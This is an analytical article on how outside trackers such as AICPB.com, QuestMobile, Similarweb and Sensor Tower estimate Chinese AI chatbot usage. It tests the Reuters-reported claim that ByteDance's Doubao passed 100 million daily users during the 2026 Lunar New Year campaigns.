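# AICPB.com and the estimate of 100 million daily users for ByteDance's Doubao

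## Daily active users and how outsiders estimate them in China

AICPB.com (in Chinese AI产品榜, "AI product ranking") is a private Chinese website that ranks AI products by use. In February 2026 Reuters reported, citing the site, that the chatbot Doubao had passed 100 million daily active users over the Lunar New Year holiday. Only the company that runs an app can count its users from server records. Everyone else has to estimate or pass on someone else's count, and how reliable their figure is depends on how they got it.

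Doubao belongs to ByteDance, the Beijing company behind the short-video services TikTok and Douyin. Its two best-financed rivals are Qwen, from the e-commerce group Alibaba, and Yuanbao, from Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. All three are general-purpose assistants that answer questions and write text, and each is available as a phone app and in a web browser.

### What an active user is

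Daily active users (DAU) are the distinct users who open a product on a given day. Weekly and monthly active users (WAU and MAU) are the distinct users who open it during a week or a month. Each user counts once per period, however often they return, so adding up a month's daily totals does not give its MAU. Dividing a month's average DAU by its MAU gives the share of days on which the average monthly user opened the product.

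For example, Tencent put the daily users of WorkBuddy, its AI assistant for office work, at more than 10 million in early November 2026, as 吕 reported in *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据，AI办公进入实战期* (2026), an article in the business daily Yicai. QuestMobile, the Chinese data firm whose estimates of app use are the most widely quoted in the market, put WorkBuddy's monthly users in October at 36.7 million, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). Dividing 10 million by 36.7 million gives 0.27, which suggests that the average monthly user opened WorkBuddy on about eight days in thirty. This is rough, since the first number is Tencent's own and the second is an outsider's estimate.

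Each company sets its own definition of an "active" user, according to the data-analytics company Chartio. Opening the app may be enough, or the user may have to take one or more particular actions. Outside trackers tend to count anyone who opens the app. Similarweb, an Israeli firm that estimates web and app traffic, defines daily active users in its help page *Daily Active Users (App)* as the number of unique users who opened an app on a given day. By that definition, someone who opens a chatbot from a holiday notification and leaves without typing a question is a daily active user.

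A ranking by monthly active users (MAU) also doesn't show how much each person uses an app. In September 2026, the average monthly user of Doubao used it 72.0 times, compared with 38.7 times for Yuanbao and under 20 for Qwen, according to QuestMobile figures reported in 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Doubao's users spent an average of 132.5 minutes in the app that month, or less than two minutes per use.

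A "user" is usually a device or an account. Tencent Cloud's *MAU*, a documentation page for companies that build apps on Tencent's tools, bases the monthly figure on a device identifier, which changes when someone deletes and reinstalls the app. Alibaba Cloud's documentation for its analytics product lists device IDs and logged-in accounts as separate metrics. Neither document covers Yuanbao or Qwen, but any count of devices can include a person with a phone and a tablet twice, and it treats a family that shares one tablet as a single user.

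Website traffic is usually measured in visits, which are an even less direct count of people. *Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual rule that a visit ends after 30 minutes of inactivity, and any later activity starts a new one. Similarweb also starts a new visit at midnight. Someone who asks a chatbot one question at breakfast, one at lunch and one in the evening makes three visits. Counts of "unique visitors" come closer to the number of people, but they too count browsers or devices rather than people.

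Estimates also depend on whether a tracker counts app and web use separately or together, since the same person may use Doubao on a phone and in an office browser on the same day. Counting only the app misses people who never installed it, while adding the app and web totals double-counts people who use both. QuestMobile's app lists cover phones only, but its WorkBuddy figure above is a total across platforms. To remove the overlap, a tracker must recognise the same person on two devices, which is hard enough that Sensor Tower, an American app-data company, sells it as a separate product.

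Which of two AI products ranks higher can depend on whether the ranking covers websites or mobile apps. In *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Moore and Zhao (2025) ranked websites using Similarweb's data and mobile apps using Sensor Tower's. Doubao came 12th in the world on the web and 4th on mobile. Quark, Alibaba's AI assistant, came 9th on the web and 47th on mobile.

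### Panels of devices

The most direct way for outsiders to estimate an app's daily use is to monitor a sample of phones, called a panel. The tracking company gets software onto these phones that logs which apps each one opens. It then calculates the share of the panel that opened the app that day and multiplies that share by the number of phones in the country. If the panel has too many phones of one type, the company should give each of them less weight when calculating the share.

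Sensor Tower's *Responsibly Sourced Data* describes a panel of this kind, with millions of devices around the world. People who agree to share data get to use apps published by the company in exchange. Sensor Tower then adds app store information, third-party datasets and its own models. Similarweb likewise combines several weighted sources and scales the result to the country's whole mobile population.

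A Chinese tracker may instead collect data through code built into other companies' apps. Aurora Mobile, a Nasdaq-listed company in Shenzhen, supplies app developers with ready-made code, mainly for sending push notifications. The code sends data to Aurora Mobile from every phone on which one of these apps is installed. According to the company's annual report for 2025, filed as *Form 20-F*, more than 1.99 million apps had used at least one of its services by the end of that year, and about 2.0 billion copies of the code contacted its servers in December. One phone can hold several copies, so this is not a count of phones. The company receives details of each device and data on which apps people install, remove and use. It cleans and models the data and sells statistics on app use to companies and investment funds.

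Unlike Sensor Tower's volunteers, people don't knowingly join Aurora's panel; Aurora relies on the consent that app developers obtain from their users. The sample is enormous, but it includes only phones that have an app with Aurora's code. Aurora argues that its data are less biased because the code is not tied to one family of apps. That is plausible, though it doesn't replace a comparison with real user counts.

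QuestMobile discloses less about its methods. Its *Company Profile* lists its databases, clients and awards, but does not give its panel size or explain how it recruits or weights devices. The research notes to its report on the smartphone market in June 2025 cite QuestMobile's own databases as the source and explain which sub-brands it counts under OPPO, vivo and Xiaomi. This is not enough information to calculate a margin of error for the most widely quoted estimates in the market.

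Suppose a country has 1 billion smartphones, and a tracker has a panel of 200,000 of them. One day, 20,000 of the panel's phones, or 10%, open a chatbot. Applying that share to all 1 billion phones gives an estimate of 100 million daily active users.

A different sample of 200,000 phones would have given a slightly different share, so the figure is uncertain by chance. For a random sample of *n* phones and a share *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.1 × 0.9/200,000), or 0.067 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error in each direction, or 1.3 million users on 1 billion phones. If the panel were a random sample, the tracker could be fairly confident that DAU was between 98.7 and 101.3 million.

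But panels are not random draws. Suppose (still inventing) that one brand accounts for 30% of the country's phones and half of the panel, and that owners of this brand are keener on the chatbot than other people:

| Invented figures | Share of all phones | Share of the panel | Opened the chatbot that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| All other phones | 70% | 50% | 5% |

The tracker observed a share of 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5%, which is 10%. The true share is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 5%, which is 8%, so the real DAU is 80 million. The estimate is 20 million too high, about fifteen times the sampling margin. A panel ten times as large would shrink the margin to 0.4 million but leave the 20 million error unchanged.

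Weighting by brand would correct this fault, provided the tracker knew the true brand shares. But people who install a tracker's apps may well be more curious about new apps than other users of the same brand, and weighting by brand would not correct for that.

Even a steady bias can distort growth rates. Suppose that over a holiday the share on other phones rises from 5% to 8%, while Brand A stays at 15%. True DAU rises 26%, from 80 to 101 million, but the unweighted panel's estimate rises only 15%, from 100 to 115 million.

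### Store ranks and downloads

A tracker with a small panel or none can start from what app stores publish. Apptopia's *How do you calculate your downloads and revenue estimates?* describes the usual procedure. The company scans Apple's App Store and Google Play every hour and records 35 data points, such as ranks, ratings and prices, for each of more than 50 countries. The owners of over 225,000 apps also share their actual download and revenue data with it. Apptopia uses those apps to work out how the public signals relate to downloads, then applies that relationship to all other apps.

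The mathematics is older than app stores. Researchers who wanted to know how many copies an online shop sold, when the shop published only sales ranks, assumed a power law:

log *Q* = α + β log(*rank*)

*Q* is the quantity sold, and α and β are constants to estimate for each category. *Evaluating Pricing Strategy Using e-Commerce Data* estimated them from purchase experiments and the sales ranks of 330 products. A product with ten sales a week ranked about 440th, and one with two sales a week ranked about 3,100th. The second product's rank number was about seven times higher and its sales were a fifth as large, so β is about −0.8.

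App downloads have the same lopsided distribution. *Mining Behavioral Patterns from Millions of Android Users* (2017) found that 3% of the apps in a Chinese Android store took about 95% of the downloads. The formula is therefore reasonable for apps, but it is weakest for the biggest ones. An app at number one that doubles its downloads stays at number one, so the tracker needs other data to detect the increase.

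Estimating users from downloads requires a second model. MobileAction, another app-data firm, says there is "no way of providing the exact figures" for active users. It takes apps whose usage it knows, looks for a correlation between their users and the previous month's downloads in each category and country, and applies it to apps whose usage it does not know. The method assumes that new downloads turn into users at about the usual rate, which may not hold when a giveaway or a burst of advertising attracts people who install the app, collect their reward and never open it again.

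Sudden surges in use have disrupted trackers' estimates before. When Meta launched the social network Threads in July 2023, it reported 100 million sign-ups in five days. Daring Fireball's *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023) quotes Anthony Bartolacci, a managing director at Sensor Tower, as telling CNBC that the launch had broken "the Sensor Tower models". Bartolacci was half joking, but a model fitted to ordinary weeks has little to go on in an unusual one, such as a holiday when several large companies promote their chatbots at once.

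Store-based estimates also depend on confidential data that app owners share, and this has led to abuse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission announced in September 2021 that App Annie, then one of the largest sellers of app data, would pay $10 million to settle fraud charges. The SEC (2021) found that from late 2014 to mid-2018 the company had used companies' real figures to alter its model's estimates, after promising those companies that it would aggregate and anonymise the data first. Its customers thought the estimates came only from a statistical model. App Annie neither admitted nor denied the findings. The firm later became data.ai and is now part of Sensor Tower. *data.ai's Data Usage Policy* describes the product as coming from a proprietary statistical model, "not a survey or study".

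### Web traffic, and a test of it

Similarweb estimates website traffic from four sources. Some site owners share their own analytics. Similarweb's own consumer products collect anonymous browsing data, so their users are in effect a panel. Partners, including internet providers, sell or share traffic data, and software collects public data from the web. Similarweb then cleans and merges the data and calibrates its models. It says it expects its estimates to follow the trend of a site's own data, but not to match it exactly.

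In a study published in *PLoS ONE*, Jansen and colleagues tested such estimates by comparing Similarweb's figures for 86 websites with those from Google Analytics over the twelve months from September 2019. Google Analytics counts visits using code on a site's own pages. On average, Similarweb's figures were 19.4% lower for visits and 38.7% lower for unique visitors. Similarweb undercounted visits on 66 sites, overcounted them on 15, and came within about 5% on the remaining five. But the sites ranked in nearly the same order on both services, with correlations of 0.95 for visits and 0.97 for unique visitors.

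The gap between the two services is wider in the paper's totals than in its percentages. Google Analytics recorded 1,703.5 million visits across the 86 sites, while Similarweb estimated 1,060.1 million, or 38% fewer. For unique visitors, the totals were 834.7 million and 439.0 million, a difference of 47%. The published percentages may be averages that count every site equally. If so, Similarweb fell furthest short on the largest sites, which matters for a leading chatbot because its site is very large.

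Some features of the test probably make Similarweb look more accurate than it is. The researchers began with 91 sites and dropped five on which the two services differed by orders of magnitude. Every site in the sample also shared its Google Analytics data with Similarweb, which uses such data in its models, so Similarweb's estimates may be less accurate for sites that don't share. But Google Analytics can overcount unique visitors. It counts cookies, the small files that a site leaves in a browser, so a person who clears them or switches browsers is counted as a new visitor. This may explain part of Similarweb's shortfall in unique visitors.

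It is also unclear whether Similarweb tends to overestimate or underestimate. Jansen and colleagues describe an earlier Czech study of 487 websites in which Similarweb's figures were too high compared with those of a local measurement service, and were within 30% of them for only 49% of the sites.

Only one of the 86 sites belonged to a Chinese organisation, and none of this tests estimates of app users. Still, it is the best indication here of how such methods perform, and it suggests that their rankings of products are more reliable than their user counts for each one. A tracker could be right that Doubao is ahead of Qwen but wrong by a third about how many people use either.

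### Why China is harder

In most countries a tracker can cover nearly all phones by watching two stores, Apple's and Google's. In China ordinary users cannot access Google Play, and Android owners get their apps from many other stores. *Beyond Google Play* (2018) sorted these into stores run by phone makers, stores run by internet companies such as Tencent and Baidu, and specialist app shops. The study collected apps from sixteen stores, which together reached more than 98% of active users. It left out the phone maker Vivo's store, one of the ten largest, because users could not download apps from it through a web page. The mix of stores may well have changed since 2018. China has no single Android chart, so a tracking method based on Apple's store and Google Play covers only iPhones there.

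In May 2024, Zhang reported in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* (2024) that Sensor Tower estimated Doubao had just over 4 million monthly users in China on iOS alone, the iPhone's operating system, the most of any chatbot there. The week before, ByteDance had announced 26 million across mobile and PC. ByteDance's figure was more than six times as large, but both could have been right because they covered different devices.

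A single multiplier for Android users per iPhone user would not fix this, because the ratio differs from app to app. Moore and Zhao found that nearly 90% of the monthly mobile users of Gemini, Google's assistant, were on Android, against 60% for ChatGPT. One iPhone user therefore represented about ten mobile users of Gemini and two and a half of ChatGPT. To estimate users on Chinese Android phones, a tracker needs a panel or code inside apps, and it has to get the mix of phone brands right.

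Chinese phone makers also complicate the count by shipping their own AI assistants with their phones. QuestMobile addresses this with a category it calls AI-native apps, which covers standalone AI apps but not AI functions inside search, shopping or messaging apps. The category also excludes preinstalled assistants, according to a note in the half-year list of August 2026, which Doubao led, as reported in 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026).

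QuestMobile has not always kept phone makers' assistants separate from native apps. Its report on March 2025, which 天天值得买's *QuestMobile 2025全域AI应用市场报告* (2026) reproduces, counted the assistants as native apps. Huawei's Xiaoyi had 157 million monthly users and OPPO's Xiaobu had 148 million, both ahead of Doubao's 115 million. Many people used more than one kind of app. Apps from internet and AI companies had 272 million monthly users and phone makers' assistants had 481 million. These figures add up to 753 million, but the total was 591 million with each user counted once. The report also counted 584 million people who used AI functions inside other apps and 209 million who used AI websites on a PC, many of them no doubt the same people.

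QuestMobile put AI-native apps at 499 million monthly users in May 2026, up 85.4% in a year, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026). That growth rate implies about 269 million in May 2025, which is close to the 272 million for internet and AI companies two months earlier and far below 591 million. The later series evidently uses the narrower definition throughout. Comparing the 591 million of 2025 with the 499 million of 2026 would therefore wrongly suggest that use of AI apps in China had fallen, when it had nearly doubled.

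## What Reuters reported from AICPB's data

The 2026 Lunar New Year holiday, also called the Spring Festival, lasted nine days from 15 February, with New Year's Eve on the 16th. Chinese internet companies have used the holiday to encourage new habits since at least 2014, when Tencent let users of its new payment service, WeChat Pay, claim small gifts of money called red envelopes. Users first had to link a bank card, and more than 8 million did so in seven days, according to the newsletter Pekingnology (2026). In 2026 Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and the search company Baidu tried the same approach with their chatbots.

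### The campaigns

Cheng (2026) reported in *Tencent unveils AI-powered social feature amid intense competition* that Tencent had set aside 1 billion yuan (about $138 million) in cash for users of its chatbot Yuanbao. The giveaway was a lottery that began on 1 February, and people earned extra draws by giving the chatbot tasks, such as estimating the calories in a holiday meal. Links to it spread so fast on WeChat, which Tencent also owns, that WeChat blocked them on 4 February. Yuanbao then switched to passwords that people could share.

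Alibaba announced a 3 billion yuan plan on 2 February and started it on the 6th, according to TechNode (2026). Anyone who updated the Qwen app got a 25-yuan voucher for orders placed in Qwen's chat box. Inviting a friend earned both people another voucher, up to 21 per person. Users placed 10 million orders through Qwen in the first nine hours, and the app crashed. On 14 February Alibaba began a second round of up to ten more vouchers each, which also covered cinema tickets, hotels and flights.

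ByteDance promoted Doubao mainly through television, as a partner of the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's variety show on Lunar New Year's Eve. An average of about 325 million people were watching the show at any minute. Viewers were invited to use Doubao to make greetings and avatars and to enter prize draws. ByteDance also gave away 100,000 prizes, such as robots and drones, and cash amounts of up to 8,888 yuan from 13 to 16 February.

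ByteDance concentrated its campaign on one evening, while Alibaba spread its vouchers over weeks. ByteDance's approach looks better on single-day peaks, and Alibaba's on usage a few days later.

The announced budgets also understate what the companies spent. The American investment bank Morgan Stanley put the total above 8 billion yuan, according to *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The bank estimated that Alibaba alone spent over 5 billion yuan. It multiplied about 200 million orders by 25 yuan and added advertising. That assumes a full voucher for every order, but Wu Jia, who runs the Qwen app, had already said on 15 February that spending was well above the announced sum, according to Deep News' *Qianwen President Wu Jia* (Qianwen is Qwen's Chinese name). ByteDance had announced no comparable figure, but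 Morgan Stanley valued its prizes alone at about 1.5 billion yuan.

### The report of 25 February

AICPB published its holiday data on Wednesday 25 February, two days after the holiday ended, and Reuters reported them the same day. The journalists, Pan and Goh, wrote that Doubao had won the contest for new users. They gave these figures for daily active users:

| | Early February | Peak, 16 February | 21 February | Peak as a multiple of early February | Share of peak held after five days |
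|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | about 25 million* | over 100 million | not given | about 4 | unknown |
| Yuanbao | 20 million | 50 million | not given | 2.5* | unknown |
| Qwen | under 10 million | 30 million | 22 million | over 3* | 73%* |

*\* Calculated from the other figures in the row.*

Dividing 100 million by four puts Doubao at about 25 million daily users in early February. If "about four times" means 3.5 to 4.5, the starting level was between 22 and 29 million, and it was higher if the peak was well above 100 million. Even with this uncertainty, the starting level is hard to reconcile with a leak TechNode (2025) reported in December that already put Doubao above 100 million daily users, or with QuestMobile's estimate of about 84 million on 10 February. This makes AICPB's starting level more doubtful than its peak, and makes the fourfold growth doubtful too.

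Qwen had 22 million daily users on 21 February, which was 73% of its peak of 30 million, or between 70% and 76% if AICPB rounded both figures to the nearest million. Some of those 22 million would have used Qwen without any holiday campaign. Qwen had fewer than 10 million daily users before the campaign, so it gained more than 20 million by the peak and still had at least 60% of that gain five days later.

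Pan and Goh presented Qwen's peak as a poor return on 3 billion yuan. By AICPB's figures, Alibaba's announced budget was as much as 150 yuan per daily user added at the peak, compared with 33 yuan for Tencent. But the vouchers also paid for sales on Alibaba's own shopping and travel platforms. QuestMobile also put Qwen's peak far higher, at 73.5 million on 7 February, which would cut the cost per added user to about a third. The article gives no budget for ByteDance, so it doesn't show how much Doubao's win cost.

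There is also no exact figure for Doubao, only "over 100 million", which could mean 101 million or 140 million. Pan and Goh say all three apps lost daily users after the peak, Yuanbao the most sharply and Qwen the least, but they give a later figure only for Qwen.

Reuters describes AICPB as a site that tracks the performance of Chinese chatbots, but does not explain how. It refers to "the Doubao app", which suggests that the count leaves out people who used Doubao in a browser, but it does not confirm this or say whether a user is a device or an account. It also gives no margin of error, which is important for a claim about passing a round number. If AICPB's estimate was 103 million and could be off by 5% either way, Doubao may not have reached 100 million.

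ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had not responded to Reuters' requests for comment by the time it published its report, on the same day the data came out. The lack of a response is neither a confirmation nor a denial.

### AICPB's data and the companies' announcements

The article's daily user figures and its conclusion about retention come from AICPB. The suggestion that the Gala "likely helped" Doubao is unattributed and appears to be the reporters' own. Alibaba and Tencent had announced the budgets weeks earlier.

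According to Pan and Goh, ByteDance said Doubao handled more than 1.9 billion AI-related queries during the Gala. Accounts of the announcement differ on the period. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also gives the total for the broadcast, which lasted almost five hours, but Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026) and Pekingnology give it for the whole of 16 February. Both describe "interactions" rather than queries, which could include more than typed questions. The total doesn't help to check AICPB's estimate, because it works out to about 19 interactions each for 100 million people or 14 each for 140 million, and neither is implausible on a night of prize draws.

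The article's last figure is nearly 200 million orders placed by Qwen users over the holiday, for goods including eggs, flight tickets and bubble tea. Pan and Goh attribute this to AICPB's data, but it almost certainly came from an Alibaba announcement. Semafor reported on 23 February, two days before AICPB published, that Alibaba had given the same total, including 55 million cups of milk tea. *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026), published by the government of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, repeats the total and also lists 35.16 million fruit teas, 11.38 million coffees and more than 3,000 tonnes of eggs, from data released on the 23rd. Nikkei Asia likewise attributes the total to Qwen.

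Alibaba had also been publishing a running count of orders. A post by Wang on the company's site reported over 120 million earlier in the campaign. An outsider with a panel of phones might estimate how many people opened Qwen, but would struggle to count their orders. AICPB most likely repeated Alibaba's total, and either AICPB or Reuters left out the attribution.

So a number attributed to AICPB is not necessarily one that AICPB measured. This matters most for Yuanbao, which AICPB lists with a peak of 50 million daily users. On 18 February, a week before AICPB published, Tencent announced that Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily users. AICPB's method may have worked well in this case, or AICPB may have taken the number from Tencent. The Reuters article gives no evidence either way. Until AICPB explains where its figure came from, the match is weak evidence that its other estimates are accurate.

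There is no similar check for Qwen, because Alibaba had still not disclosed official daily numbers when Michigan Public (2026) covered the campaigns on 30 March. Qwen's order count does allow a rough check. Alibaba's users placed about 120 million orders from 6 to 12 February, or 17 million a day, according to Wallstreetcn. If Qwen never had more than 30 million daily users, as AICPB's data imply, orders that week averaged more than one a day for every two people who opened the app. That is possible when the tea is free and people hold several vouchers, but the rate is high enough to give some reason to think that AICPB's figure for Qwen is too low.

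### "A private survey"

Pan and Goh call the source "a private survey" in their first sentence. A survey normally means asking a sample of people questions, and a questionnaire could hardly yield separate totals for 16 and 21 February. Their later description of AICPB as a site that tracks chatbots fits the data better. Reporters on the Chinese economy often use "private survey" to distinguish a private firm's data from official statistics, which may be where the phrase came from. It is misleading here because readers may assume that the number came from a questionnaire given to a sample of known size. "Estimates from a private tracking site" would have been safer, though even that assumes AICPB produced all the estimates itself.

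In the same sentence, Reuters says that Doubao attracted over 100 million daily users "during" the holiday. It gives the date Doubao passed that level, 16 February, the night of the Gala, only further down in the article. A reader who stops at the first sentence could easily mistake a one-day peak for the normal level over the nine days.

Some later accounts kept only this looser version. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026), an April overview of Chinese AI in Fortune, gave Doubao "100 million daily active users over the Chinese New Year holiday", omitting the source, the date and the word "over" before the figure. *Doubao AI*, ChoZan's guide to the chatbot, says daily users passed 100 million but also names no source or day. Each makes an outside estimate for one evening read like an established fact about the holiday.

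National Technology News' *ByteDance's Doubao tops Lunar New Year AI race* keeps AICPB's name and the date but attributes too much to the site. It cites AICPB for Alibaba's 3 billion yuan, Tencent's 1 billion and Doubao's benefit from the Gala, none of which Pan and Goh attribute to AICPB. Someone who read only this version would think AICPB had investigated the companies' spending.

### Did Qwen keep its users best?

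AICPB concluded from its data that Doubao and Yuanbao faced trouble keeping their new users. It said Qwen "showed the strongest retention" and attributed this to Qwen's focus on "practical, everyday use cases".

Morgan Stanley's analysis of QuestMobile's data gives the ranking some support. It also put Qwen first, Doubao second and Yuanbao last. Yuanbao had fallen back almost to its pre-campaign level, while Doubao and Qwen stayed above theirs.

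But AICPB's published figures are daily totals, so they don't measure retention, which is the share of particular users who come back. They show only the level of use that Qwen held after the peak. Some of its 22 million users on 21 February may have opened it for the first time that week, and many of those who used it on the 16th may have already left.

How Doubao and Qwen rank also depends on whether one compares the share of peak users they kept or the number of users they gained since early February. The article doesn't give AICPB's figure for Doubao on 21 February, but suppose, for illustration, that it had fallen from 100 million to 70 million. Doubao would then have kept 70% of its peak, slightly less than Qwen's 73%, but it would have gained 45 million daily users since early February, compared with between 12 and 22 million for Qwen.

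AICPB's explanation is weaker than its ranking. Morgan Stanley warned that Qwen's high level after the holiday was partly due to Alibaba's vouchers, whose expiry date the company had moved from 23 February to 28 February and then to 3 March. People could still use them to order through Qwen on 21 February, the last day for which Reuters gives a figure. ByteDance had ended its cash draw on the 16th. Pekingnology reported that Yuanbao's giveaway ended on the 17th, while Wallstreetcn gave the 23rd. AICPB was therefore comparing Qwen during its promotion with at least one app, Doubao, whose promotion had ended.

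Vouchers from the second round were valid until 30 April, according to Deep News' *Qianwen Extends Free Service by Three Days with Additional Discounts*, so the subsidy would still have affected Qwen's numbers in late March.

The time people spent in the apps also suggests that the vouchers mattered. In the week of 16 to 22 February, the average Qwen user spent 3 minutes a day in the app, down from 6.3 minutes before the campaign, according to Morgan Stanley. Doubao's average fell only from 10.2 to 8.7 minutes. Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026), a second article on the same report, takes Qwen's short sessions as a sign that people came to redeem coupons rather than to use the AI. That may be too harsh, because an assistant designed to let people order tea in two or three messages should have short sessions.

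Orders slowed even while the vouchers were valid. Qwen took about 17 million orders a day in the first week, then about 7 million a day between 12 and 23 February, for a total of roughly 80 million in that second period. Part of the drop may be because people had used up their first vouchers and shops had closed for the holiday.

None of this proves AICPB wrong. Morgan Stanley said that the vouchers explained only part of Qwen's resilience, and a subsidy can start a habit that outlasts it, as Tencent's red envelopes did for WeChat Pay. But a bank card linked to WeChat Pay stays linked, whereas someone who orders tea through Qwen can go back to a delivery app the next day. The data ended on 21 February, so it could not show whether people found Qwen useful enough to keep ordering at full price.

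## Who runs AICPB.com and what its rankings count

Li Bangzhu is the only person press coverage links to AICPB. Chow, in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*, a South China Morning Post article on app use in August 2025, calls Li the site's founder and quotes Li's view that ByteDance was "very serious" about improving Doubao. The article's user numbers come from QuestMobile, not AICPB. Li's name may be a pen name. *Bangzhu* is the Latin spelling of 榜主, "owner of the ranking", and 榜 is also the last character of AICPB's Chinese name. Chow doesn't give the name in Chinese characters, so this is a guess, but the match seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

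AICPB probably began publishing in the summer of 2023. Its website ranking for May 2026 was issue 36, according to 36Kr's *Claude奔10亿、DeepSeek破5亿、3D生成双雄飙升47%* (2026). If AICPB never skipped a month, the first issue covered June 2023, two months before ByteDance launched Doubao.

Two Chinese technology news outlets, 36Kr and 硅星人 (roughly "Silicon Star people"), publish the ranking jointly with AICPB. 36Kr ran the May list on 8 June with a commentary aimed largely at people starting companies. It advised them to watch tools that generate 3D models, because monthly visits to two of them, Meshy and Tripo3D, had each risen about 47%. The commentary exaggerates a little. Claude, the chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, had 972 million monthly visits, which 36Kr describes as approaching 1 billion in one sentence and as having reached it in another.

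It is unclear how AICPB makes money. In a notice on the May list, AICPB asks to be credited when its data is quoted non-commercially, which suggests that commercial users need a separate arrangement, perhaps a paid one. Selling anything to the companies it ranks could affect its independence, but neither 36Kr nor Reuters mentions whether it does.

### Visits for websites, monthly users for apps

AICPB ranks websites by monthly visits and apps by monthly active users. The daily figures that Reuters reported belong to neither ranking.

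The website ranking has separate lists for the whole world, Chinese products, Chinese products aimed at foreign users and the fastest growers. In May 2026 ChatGPT led the world list with 5.75 billion visits, followed by Microsoft's New Bing with 3.66 billion, Google's Gemini with 2.99 billion and Claude. DeepSeek, a chatbot from a Chinese start-up of the same name, came fifth in the world and first among Chinese products with 541 million visits, up 11% from April. The next Chinese products were Nano AI Search from the internet company 360 (198 million visits), Doubao (164 million), Kimi from the start-up Moonshot AI (46 million) and Qwen (44 million).

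Apps rank in a very different order from websites. AICPB's app ranking of 3 March 2026 put Doubao second in the world and Qwen third, behind ChatGPT, according to a GMT8 Press (2026) article that looks like a machine translation of a Yicai item. QuestMobile's report on the first half of 2026 gave Doubao 382 million monthly app users in China, Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million, according to TechNode. Qwen had only a twelfth as many website visits as DeepSeek, despite having more app users.

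One reason is that many of DeepSeek's visitors are outside China. ToolsWithAI's *China AI Products Web Traffic TOP 20* (2026), an anonymous web page, gives China's share of each site's traffic in February 2026. The table applies those shares to AICPB's May figures:

| | Website visits, May 2026 (AICPB) | China's share, February 2026 (ToolsWithAI) | Implied visits from China | Monthly app users, mid-2026 (QuestMobile) |
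|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 541 million | 39% | 212 million | 130 million |
| Doubao | 164 million | 93% | 152 million | 382 million |
| Kimi | 46 million | 52% | 24 million | not given |
| Qwen | 44 million | 92% | 41 million | 167 million |

If we count only visits from China, DeepSeek has 1.4 times as many as Doubao, down from 3.3 times, and Qwen moves ahead of Kimi. The exact numbers aren't very reliable, because the figures for China's share of each site's visits are three months older than the visit counts and come from a weak source.

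Most of the remaining difference probably comes from whether people use a product on a phone or in a browser. DeepSeek's site had about 1.6 visits from China for every monthly app user, compared with 0.4 for Doubao and 0.2 for Qwen. Doubao and Qwen are mainly phone apps, so a website ranking misses most of their use. The ranking also counts visits rather than people.

### What AICPB counts as an AI product

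A website's rank also depends on which pages AICPB counts as part of the product. ToolsWithAI put Nano AI Search at 5.9 million visits in February, while AICPB put it at 198 million in May, 33 times as many. The two rankings probably count different pages, and AICPB may include ordinary 360 search pages that show AI answers. Growth is unlikely to explain the gap, because Nano AI Search probably already had at least 164 million visits in April. ByteDance's Coze topped AICPB's domestic growth list for May with a gain of 20.84%, and Nano AI Search, which AICPB also ranks as a domestic product, should have grown no faster. New Bing's 3.66 billion visits probably include plain web searches too.

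Companies can change a website ranking just by rearranging their sites. In August 2025, four Google products entered Moore and Zhao's website ranking because Google had moved them to separate domains.

AICPB's app ranking also covers more than chatbots. In *持续关注 AI 产品格局，政策引导行业发展*, the brokerage Huajin Securities (2025) lists Quark, Baidu Netdisk, Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and the role-play app Talkie among the top ten for July 2025. Baidu Netdisk is an online storage service with added AI functions, and someone who opens it only to retrieve a file presumably counts as a user of an AI product. QuestMobile's AI-native category would leave out such an app, so a product's positions in the two rankings aren't comparable. This matters less for Doubao, which is a standalone chatbot.

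### Qwen's monthly and daily users

AICPB's monthly figure for Qwen is hard to reconcile with its daily ones. GMT8 Press reports 2.03 billion monthly users for Qwen, which must be a mistranslation of 203 million, since Chinese uses 100 million as a unit for large numbers. It also reports growth of 552%, so if the ranking covers February and the growth is from January, Qwen had about 31 million monthly users in January.

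According to AICPB figures reported by Reuters, Qwen had under 10 million daily users in early February and 30 million at its peak. If it had 10 million on each of the first five days of the month and 30 million on each of the other 23, the daily totals would add up to 740 million, meaning that each of the 203 million monthly users used it on an average of 3.6 days. The true average must be lower, because Qwen was below its peak on most days.

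That is possible, because Alibaba was giving away tea that month and many people may have opened the app once or twice to use a voucher. But it is hard to reconcile with AICPB's praise for Qwen's retention, since the 22 million people who used Qwen on 21 February were only about one in nine of that month's users. The daily figures may instead be too low, as Qwen's order numbers also suggested, or the monthly figure may be too high. AICPB may also have taken the daily and monthly figures from different sources.

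### Monthly users in late 2024

In autumn 2024, Jiang's South China Morning Post article *China's hottest AI bot?* cited AICPB for Doubao's 51 million monthly users in China, compared with 12.5 million for Baidu's Wenxiaoyan and 10 million for Kimi.

AICPB's ranking for November 2024 put Doubao at 59.98 million and Wenxiaoyan at 12.99 million. A blog post, *China's AI Chatbot Market Sees ByteDance's Doubao Leading Through Innovation and Accessibility* (2025), rounds both figures and puts Kimi at 12.8 million, presumably from the same ranking.

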